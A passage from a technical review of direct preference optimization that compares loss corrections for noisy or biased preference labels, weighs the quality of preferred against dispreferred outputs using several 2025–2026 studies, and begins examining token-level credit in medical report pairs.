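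*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) shows mathematically that tolerance to flips also depends on the number of pairs and on how tightly clustered and well separated the data are. A model learning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones should therefore tolerate more flips than one learning to tell sound contract clauses from subtly defective ones. The studies also differ in model, $\beta$ and the source of the outputs, so a threshold such as 30% can't safely be applied to other datasets.

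### Three corrections to the loss

Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair. The same pair with its label reversed has the loss $\ell(-m)$. Label smoothing, or conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Smoothing stops any one label from pushing the modelled preference probability too close to 1. Once that probability exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient changes sign and pulls the margin back. But smoothing repeats the shrinkage caused by flipped labels rather than undoing it. In the example above, the flips reduce the preference from 0.9 to 0.76, and smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.18$ reduces it again to 0.66. This second reduction lowers the score difference from 1.1 to about 0.7.

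The debiased loss (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the reversed loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the correct order has margin $m$, and the dataset shows that order with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reverse with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaged over both cases, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and the coefficient of $\ell(m)$ is $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$. The expected loss therefore equals the loss that clean labels would give. This requires the right $\varepsilon$ and enough pairs for the average over the training data to be close to the expected loss. Each pair, including the wrong ones, pushes the model harder toward its labelled order than it would under DPO.

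Symmetric losses avoid the need to know $\varepsilon$. A loss is symmetric if $\ell_s(m) + \ell_s(-m)$ is always the same constant $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell_s(m) = \sigma(-m)$, for which $K = 1$. Random flips then change the average loss to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_s(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell_s(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_s(m) + \varepsilon K.$$

This is the clean loss scaled down, plus a constant, so the same model minimises both as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. However, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the outputs, not the size of the gaps between them. Nishimori and colleagues' guarantee that the trained model improves also assumes unlimited data.

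The factor that scales each update shows how the methods differ in practice. In this table, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for cDPO and rDPO, and a negative margin means the model currently ranks the pair in the opposite order to its label.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
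| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

With the sigmoid loss, a pair has almost no effect on training if the model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also means the model hardly learns from an expert's correction of a confident mistake, which is the most important kind of pair to learn from.

### How much the corrections help

Nishimori and colleagues compared all three on the same data. They gave rDPO the true rate of added flips, which a developer would not normally know. Their table also includes the ramp loss, which is also symmetric, and the loss from a method called ROPO, which mixes the DPO and sigmoid losses.

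| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Neither cDPO nor rDPO improved on plain DPO by more than 0.1 points in these columns. The sigmoid loss gained 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. It also gained 1.3 and 3.0 points when no labels were flipped, perhaps because the original labels already contain errors or the loss has some other advantage.

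Chowdhury and colleagues had better results with rDPO. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 preference pairs. The sentiment classifier that had set the original labels also scored the outputs, from 0 to 1. DPO scored 0.99 when trained on clean data and 0.88 when trained on the flipped data, compared with 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO on the same flipped data. These conditions are close to ideal for the formula, since the preference has one simple dimension, the flips are random and the researchers know their rate.

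On HH, where the true error rate is unknown, they tried four values of $\varepsilon$ and found that 0.1 worked best for rDPO. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. They used the same $\varepsilon$ for cDPO without tuning it for that method, so the comparison somewhat favours rDPO.

Corrections can also do harm when labels are fairly clean. Cho and colleagues compared cDPO with plain DPO on three models and seven test sets, with no added flips, and cDPO lost in 18 of the 21 comparisons. On Nectar, another general-purpose dataset, the full ROPO method won only 25.9% of comparisons with DPO when there were no added flips, but 69.3% when there were 30%. (Their tables also list an "rDPO", but the paper they cite for it is about length bias, so those figures may not describe the debiased loss.)

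*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the same pattern in one of the few tests near a specialism, where a model turns instructions about priorities in a public-health programme into a reward function. Without added noise, plain DPO scored 55.0 and two robust methods scored 40.0 and 35.3. At a moderate noise level, DPO fell to 45.0 and the robust methods reached 54.8 and 63.9. A team therefore needs a rough estimate of its labelling error rate before it can tell whether a robust method is worth using.

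### Correcting pairs one at a time

A single $\varepsilon$ treats every pair as equally doubtful. If several experts label each pair, a developer can use the share who preferred an output, $\hat p$, as a soft label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\hat p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

If three of four pharmacists prefer the cautious warfarin answer, $\hat p$ is 0.75 and the target margin in training is about 1.1. This keeps information that a majority vote would discard, though four votes give only a rough estimate of a probability.

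*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) points out a weakness in this loss. When experts split evenly on a pair, the loss pulls the margin back to zero, which changes the model even though the pair gives no reason to prefer either output. The paper's alternative multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by $2\hat p - 1$, so an evenly split pair has no effect. This worked better than the soft version of cDPO when most labels were only moderately confident. However, a language model supplied those soft labels, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles disagreements between experts.

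Other methods estimate the reliability of each label during training. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a method that learns a weight for each pair. PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, uses the model's own margin to set how far each label is treated as correct, reversed or a tie. On the Nectar dataset, it matched DPO when no extra labels were flipped and won 72.3% of comparisons when 30% were flipped.

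This is riskier with expert labels, because the method can overrule an expert whenever the model strongly disagrees, and a general-purpose model is likely to be confidently wrong in a specialist field. The margin also detects errors imperfectly. With 20% random flips, it ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. When Cho and colleagues instead corrupted what they call hard pairs, the figure was 29% at the lowest corruption rate, well below chance, and 59% at the highest. They warn that the pairs they left alone also contain natural errors, which makes the detector look worse than it is.

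### When the errors lean one way

Suppose that experts tend to favour answers that sound confident. Let $\Delta r$ be the true difference in quality between two outputs, $\Delta s$ the difference in how confident they sound, and $b$ the strength of the experts' lean. Their labels then follow

$$\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \Delta r + b\,\Delta s.$$

Nothing in this formula shrinks $b$. If the correct answer is better by 0.5 but the wrong one gains 1.2 from its confident tone, experts choose the correct answer only 33% of the time. Ten thousand labels would give the same result as a hundred, with more certainty. The model learns the preference for a confident tone at full strength and can apply it to questions no expert has labelled. A preference for long answers would work the same way.

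Two datasets with the same error rate can therefore produce very different models. In one, 20% of the labels might be wrong at random, which weakens every preference but doesn't reverse any. In the other, the wrong 20% might all fall in the quarter of pairs that set a hesitant correct answer against a confident wrong one, so that 80% of the labels in that quarter are wrong. A model trained on the second dataset would learn most of the subject well but would also learn to prefer confident mistakes, and its average score might not reveal this.

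The corrections don't help here because they all assume that the error rate is the same everywhere. Label smoothing weakens the training signal from correct and wrong labels alike. A symmetric loss follows the majority label, which is wrong in that quarter. The debiased loss is even worse, because with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the terms for the correct order cancel in the affected quarter, and the average loss is exactly what it would be if the wrong order were certain.

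Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. A model trained on such labels could learn to favour GPT-4's style. But their analysis assumes that errors don't depend on the content of the pair, which they list as a limitation.

A different training method may reduce some biases. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the language model to match the scores of a separate reward model. This method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The method seems unlikely to remove a bias that all the experts share, since a reward model trained on their labels would probably learn it too.

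### What this means for a few hundred expert pairs

Random errors at the rates experts plausibly make did not wipe out the benefit of DPO in any of the flip experiments, which is some reassurance for a small team. But these experiments used thousands of pairs, and the arithmetic describes averages. If 18% of labels are flipped at random, the number of wrong labels will usually be within about 110 of 3,600 in a set of 20,000 pairs, but anywhere from 33 to 57 in a set of 250.

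The errors also spread unevenly over topics. If 250 pairs cover 50 topics with five pairs each, about two topics will by chance have more wrong labels than right ones. On those topics, even random errors can train the model to prefer the worse answers. Small teams may also train on the same pairs several times, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise individual wrong labels. Cho and colleagues used each pair only once, as did Nishimori and colleagues.

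How much harm a wrong label does also depends on the pair. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that, in a simplified model, flipping a label does more damage when the two outputs are very different, so someone who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm than the same number of random errors would.

Estimating $\varepsilon$ is also difficult at this scale. Suppose two experts both label 50 of the pairs and agree on 71%. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which implies an error rate between 9% and 30% even if all errors are independent. Over that range, the amount rDPO adds to the factor for every pair goes from 0.11 to 0.75. If the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is above the true rate, the average loss also keeps falling as margins grow, so training pushes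 the model towards ever more extreme preferences.

These win rates may also understate the harm that wrong labels do in medicine or law, because a judge such as GPT-4o-mini can rate general helpfulness but may miss that an answer about warfarin is dangerous. A team that measures this harm for itself needs a large enough test set. When Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO with three random seeds, its win rate on 80 test prompts had a standard deviation of 7.8 points. A test that small could easily miss the whole 4.9-point loss that Nishimori and colleagues found at 40% flips.

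## Which matters more, a good preferred output or a bad dispreferred one?

A correct label doesn't settle how good the two outputs need to be. The pharmacist could spend another ten minutes turning the cautious warfarin answer into an excellent one, or she could leave it as it is and label the next pair. Two studies from 2025 seem to support opposite choices. Pan and colleagues, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the preferred output limits what DPO can achieve. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from the difference between two weak outputs, even if it could already write something better than either. (A different Geng and colleagues built ProMedical.) Domain evidence is missing, so this section relies on these two studies, although both used general-purpose data and neither tested a domain model.

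### Changing one output at a time

Pan and colleagues gathered five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort them into tiers, from "best" to "worst". They then ran DPO on different pairs of tiers, starting each run from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges how often the trained model's answers beat a reference model's, with a correction for length. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap is the difference between the two tiers' average reward scores.

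| Preferred / dispreferred | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 79.0 |

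Raising the preferred output from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing only the dispreferred output moved the score by 2.9 points. The dispreferred outputs covered a wider range of reward scores, so their smaller effect isn't due to a narrower range.

A better preferred output also widens the gap between the two outputs, so the 10.7-point difference combines the effects of quality and gap. But training on the best/high pairs scored 7.8 points higher than training on the low/worst pairs, despite the smaller gap, so the gap alone can't explain the results. Pan and colleagues also built datasets that kept the preferred outputs the same and varied the dispreferred ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. When they held the gap at about 3.5 and raised the reward of both outputs by roughly two points,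 the score rose from 24.3 to 33.0.

This is good evidence that preferred outputs matter more on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that their quality sets a ceiling. The low/worst pairs alone doubled the starting score and account for more than half of the total gain from 12.7 to 36.5. Each step down in the quality of the dispreferred output also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score a little. The pattern is less regular on the other benchmarks, and it doesn't hold on a second, much smaller set of prompts.

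Replacing low-quality preferred outputs with the best ones added only 3.4 points on knowledge and 1.1 on mathematics. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was larger, but a reward model assigned the quality tiers and another language model judged the answers, so some of that gain may reflect preferences the two models share. The knowledge and mathematics results would probably matter more to a hospital.

### Learning from two weak outputs

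Geng and colleagues also began with UltraFeedback, but removed every answer written by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They used the remaining answers to train the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, presumably because it learned to imitate weaker models. DPO on the same preferred answers, each paired with a worse one, raised the average to 64.5, which is only a small gain over the original model but 8.4 points higher than the SFT result.

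A second experiment replaced quality with a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Preferred output | Dispreferred output | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
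| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on the answers with three headings lowered the count because the model already wrote more than three. DPO taught the model to prefer more headings, and it kept adding them until almost every word was a heading. The reversed pairs and the equal pairs show that the direction of the difference caused this increase, not DPO itself. Similarly, if experts keep choosing the answer with one extra safety warning, a model could learn to fill its answers with warnings, even though no expert saw or wanted such an answer.

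Answer quality is harder to isolate than headings, and its effects were smaller. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, the 8B model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with the preference reversed lowered the score to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

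Their largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred output and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every dispreferred one, so nobody had to judge the answers. Before DPO, Tülu averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks and the 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5, so the preferred outputs were about as good as what Tülu could write itself. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which was made with much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0.

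These weak pairs raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2 to 36.1, although the 3B Qwen model itself scores only 17.8. Tülu's new score almost equals the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues reached with their best preferred outputs. The comparison is rough, because Geng and colleagues had about 265,000 pairs available and the teams ran the benchmark with different settings. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't do much better than its preferred examples.

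### A formula that fits both results

Pan and colleagues derive a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the share of preferred outputs that consist of answer $y$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ its share of dispreferred outputs. Suppose the two halves of each pair are independent draws. Pairs that place answer $a$ above answer $b$ then occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the margin between $a$ and $b$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of those two numbers. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in relative log-probability, so dividing by $\beta$ gives

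$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

An invented case with only three possible answers shows how this works:

| | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of preferred outputs | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Share of dispreferred outputs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
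| Ratio of the two shares | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Trained model, $\beta = 1$ | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Trained model, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

For $\beta = 1$, multiplying the reference probabilities by the ratios gives 0.90, 0.40 and 0.06. Dividing by their sum, 1.36, gives the good answer a probability of 0.66. For $\beta = 0.5$, the same calculation uses the squares of the ratios. In both cases the trained model gives the good answer more often than that answer appears among the preferred outputs.

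The formula also covers the situation Geng and colleagues studied, in which both sources are weaker than the model. Suppose the three answers have shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 among the preferred outputs and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 among the dispreferred ones. Imitating the preferred outputs would lower the good answer's probability from 0.30 towards 0.20. With $\beta = 1$, the formula raises it to 0.45, because the good answer is twice as common among the preferred outputs as among the dispreferred ones.

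Pan and colleagues nevertheless say it would be unreasonable to expect outputs much better than the preferred ones. They illustrate this with a special case in which $\beta = 1$ and the dispreferred outputs come from the reference model, so the formula gives exactly the preferred distribution. But they trained with $\beta = 0.1$, which raises every ratio in the formula to the tenth power and makes the good answer in the table practically certain.

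Real training stops long before that point, and the formula leaves out much of what happens along the way. It assumes unlimited data and a model that can set the probability of each answer freely. It also assumes that the answers in a pair are drawn independently, which is not true of some expert data, such as a report paired with a copy that has one altered detail. The formula shows that a model can in principle surpass its examples, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

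### Why two weak sources can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a language model. A student with weights $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker one, $\theta_r$. If both teachers' weights have length one, training on average moves the student along

$$\theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta_r),$$

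where $\lambda$ grows with the amount of training. Each teacher may point well away from the true weights, but the stronger one points closer to them, so the difference leans towards the truth. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. These do harm when they line up with errors that the student already makes.

In a space with many dimensions, randomly placed errors rarely line up. For a student that is right 80% of the time and two teachers, one right 70% of the time and the other 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student once the space has more than about 2,000 dimensions.

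The assumption of random errors is the weak point in a specialist field, because language models learn from much the same text. If the student and both teachers have learned an outdated dosing rule, both outputs will repeat it, and training on the pair can't correct the error.

### One kind of online DPO is close to imitation

Some teams keep a fixed set of good answers and pair each with whatever the model currently writes, drawing new outputs as training goes on. Pan and colleagues show that this is almost the same as SFT. While margins are small, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is about one half for every pair. The term for the dispreferred outputs then averages to zero, because those outputs come from the model itself:

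$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Some of the model's outputs are better than others, but without any selection among them, the pushes against them cancel. For small $\beta$, what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\!\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\right],$$

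which is SFT on the preferred outputs with a mild pull towards the reference model.

The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. With the best UltraFeedback answers as preferred outputs, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 37.6. On the other four benchmarks, the two differed by less than a point. A clinic that has doctors write ideal answers and pairs them with unchecked outputs from its own model can therefore expect little improvement over SFT, at greater cost.

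The equivalence holds only if nobody selects the dispreferred outputs. If an expert or an automatic test keeps only the wrong ones, the second term no longer cancels, and the pairs carry information about mistakes. The equivalence also doesn't apply to Eeyore, where a professional chose between two replies from the same model.

### Good answers that appear in neither half

Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that would severely limit learning from weak pairs. Under the theorem, a training step does not change the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data as either a preferred or a dispreferred output.

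The proof treats each answer as if it had its own number that training could adjust separately. A language model has no such numbers, because it uses the same weights for every answer. To a first approximation, one training step on a pair changes the log-probability of an unseen answer $y_h$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_h\mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)\cdot\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

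where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, which would be a coincidence. Answers that share features with the preferred output tend to gain, and answers that share features with the dispreferred one tend to lose.

The bold headings are a clear counterexample. No training answer had more than three headings, yet the trained model wrote 81. Training could also make a good answer less likely if that answer appears in no pair. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO takes probability from other responses and concentrates it on the one the model is already most confident about.

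The theorem's basic idea is still sensible. Preference pairs can make a model do more of something it already knows how to do, but they are a poor way to supply a missing fact. If a guideline changed last month and neither output gives the new threshold, the model can't learn it from the label. Tülu's results with the Qwen pairs are loosely consistent with this. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.2 to 42.6, while its score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, rose only from 29.6 to 31.7.

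### How far the two studies conflict

The quality of the preferred outputs explains much of the disagreement. The starting model doesn't, since both teams used Tülu-3-8B-SFT for their main results. SFT on the best outputs in Pan and colleagues' data raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, so those outputs were far better than Tülu's own, and imitating them gave most of the benefit. In Geng and colleagues' filtered UltraFeedback data, the preferred outputs were worse than the model's own, so imitating them made the model worse, and only the difference between preferred and dispreferred outputs was useful.

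Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score a sample of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the preferred and dispreferred outputs grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The preferred outputs also couldn't be much worse than those of the starting model, Tülu. Qwen 1.5B was clearly below that level, averaging 45.8 against Tülu's 57.2. Using its answers as the preferred outputs raised Tülu's average by 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 for the 3B model's.

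Both studies therefore find that improving poor preferred outputs helps. Once those outputs match the model's own in quality, Geng and colleagues found little further benefit, whereas Pan and colleagues' scores kept rising. The choice of benchmark may explain much of this difference. In Pan and colleagues' results, going from high-quality to the best preferred outputs added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about one point each on MMLU and GSM8K. A gain like that on one benchmark would barely show in an average over eleven.

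Training on pairs in which both outputs are strong can even make a model worse. This happened to Tülu when the preferred outputs came from Qwen 72B and the dispreferred ones came from the 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues found that both outputs became less probable during this training, and suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers better than its own. Model size may also be a poor way to label which output is better when the two models are nearly equal. Pan and colleagues' best/high pairs, for which a reward model compared the answers to each prompt, also had a small gap in quality but caused no such damage.

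*Olmo 3* reports that using better models to generate the answers did not improve on the older OLMo 2 preference data. The new pairs improved only after the Olmo team paid attention to the difference between the two outputs.

### Later experiments complicate both accounts

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that the dispreferred output matters more than Pan and colleagues had found. They trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, keeping the prompts and preferred solutions fixed. Every dispreferred program failed at least one test, so the labels were correct. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of new problems when the dispreferred programs came from its own original version, and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. At every size, training worked better with dispreferred outputs from smaller models than with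 those from the trained model itself.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own likely mistakes are less useful as dispreferred outputs because they are often near misses, which share so much with the correct program that DPO has little to contrast. They also had one source write eight candidates for each problem, and compared wrong programs that passed the same share of tests. Programs to which the reference model assigned a lower probability worked better, with 63.1% against 61.9% in the clearest case. But at three of the four model sizes, the dispreferred text still had to look like code, since replacing it with gibberish gave about the same result as SFT on the preferred programs alone.

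Sorting outputs into tiers by reward score, as Pan and colleagues did, could miss effects of this kind because a model can learn more from one output than from another that is equally bad. It's unclear whether the finding carries over to medicine or law. A near miss in code fails a test like any other error, but in a prescription it may be exactly what the pharmacist wants the model to avoid.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the main result of Geng and colleagues holds for mathematical reasoning. SFT on solutions from a weak 7-billion-parameter model lowered Nemotron-8B's score. But DPO with those solutions as the preferred outputs and a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions as the dispreferred ones raised the score about as much as DPO on verified solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

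Lee and colleagues then sorted solutions from a single model by whether the final answer was right. Nemotron scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after DPO on any of the four combinations of right and wrong answers, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters as well as the answer. But the solutions were sampled at random, and there is no obvious reason why those with wrong answers would contain better reasoning. Part of the gain may come from DPO on this kind of text in general, so an improvement of one or two points is weak evidence that a particular difference in quality caused it.

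In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results for learning from the gap between a better and a worse answer. They took the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, in which a language model had ranked answers from many models, and replaced those answers with ones from a larger and a smaller model in a single family. Training on the original pairs raised the OLMo model's average score by 4.8 points, while training on the new pairs lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several families and sizes.

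The larger models were stronger than the model in training, so these pairs had good preferred outputs as well as a gap in quality. The model still learned almost nothing from them. Curci and colleagues attribute this to differences in length and formatting that reveal which model wrote an answer. For example, Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. Drawing the answers from nine models supports their explanation, since it improved the average for three of the four models they trained this way, but the results stayed well below those with ranked answers.

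Geng and colleagues had matched the results of the official preference data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model using a single pair of Qwen models, so the two studies disagree despite quite similar setups. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which preference pairs from a 7- and a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. A team can't assume that pairing any larger model with any smaller one will work.

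### Should experts correct answers or rank them?

None of these experiments gave the same experts equal time for each task, so any advice is inferred from general-purpose results. The advice depends mainly on how the best available outputs compare with what the model already writes.

To help find out which matters more, a team can run SFT on a few hundred of its preferred outputs and test the model on separate questions. A clear improvement suggests that those outputs are better than the model's own, and that imitating them will provide much of the benefit. If the model gets worse, the outputs may be too weak to imitate, though they could still be useful in preference pairs. The trial isn't conclusive, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also lost 1.2 points from SFT on its own answers.

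Correcting an output is a better use of an expert's time than ranking several when none is acceptable or all lack the same fact. Ranking can't add a drug interaction that every answer omits. If the expert edits one of the model's answers, the edited version can be the preferred output and the original the dispreferred one. The two then differ mainly where the expert made changes, which avoids many of the unwanted differences in length and style found in other pairs.

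When the model often produces a good answer among several attempts, choosing one is quicker and probably sufficient. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairing the best answer with a random other one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. An expert who reads five answers can therefore pick the best without ranking the rest, as long as the answer paired with it is actually worse. Making bad answers worse is rarely a good use of a specialist's time, because a small model can supply them at almost no cost.

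A hospital that trains a small local model on answers from a much stronger commercial one should be careful about ranking those answers into preference pairs. Both answers in a pair may be far better than anything the local model can write, as with the Qwen 72B pairs that made Tülu worse. SFT on the better answers is the safer first step, and preference pairs can follow once the local model's answers are closer in quality to the commercial model's.

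Time also limits how much a team can correct. At LegalRewardBench's 25 minutes a pair, 100 hours is enough to judge 240 pairs, or 120 if correcting the better answer takes another 25 minutes. A sensible compromise is to correct only the chosen answers that still contain a serious error or omission. In the pair about the unpaid fine, for example, a student who had just compared the two answers could have added the missing three-month deadline in one sentence.

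## What does the model actually learn from the difference between two outputs?

Even with a correct label and two outputs of suitable quality, DPO rewards every difference between them, whether or not it was the expert's reason for choosing. In an invented pair of chest X-ray reports, the preferred one reads "Opacity in the left lower lobe", and the dispreferred one reads "There appears to be an area of increased opacity in the right lower lobe". The radiologist chose the first because the opacity is on the left, but it is also shorter and more direct.

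The log-probability of a report is a sum over its tokens, so the DPO margin is a sum as well:

$$m = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})} \;-\; \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}.$$

Training multiplies the gradient of every term by the same factor, $\sigma(-m)$. As Zhao, Wang and Wu point out in *Se-DPO* (2026), this treats all tokens as if they contributed equally to the preference. Two models can therefore reach the same margin in very different ways:

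| Change in log-probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "left" in the preferred report | +1.0 | 0 |
| Other words in the preferred report | 0 | +0.5 |
| "right" in the dispreferred report | −1.0 | 0 |
| Other words in the dispreferred report | 0 | −1.5 |
| Preferred minus dispreferred | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, both models have a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.60. Model A has become better at naming the side, while model B has only learned to write more concisely.

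Over a whole dataset, training may well favour model B's solution. "Left" is correct for some patients and "right" for others, so the pushes towards each word largely cancel unless the model connects them to the image. If the preferred reports are nearly always shorter, the pushes towards brevity add up, and the model can learn to write shorter reports without using the image.

### Which words get the reward?

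*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* measured what models that read medical images learned about each token, using the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log-ratio equals the reward for the token itself plus the change that the token makes to the value of continuing the text. Because of this second term, comparing two tokens in the same report would be misleading, so the study compared different models on the same token in the same context.

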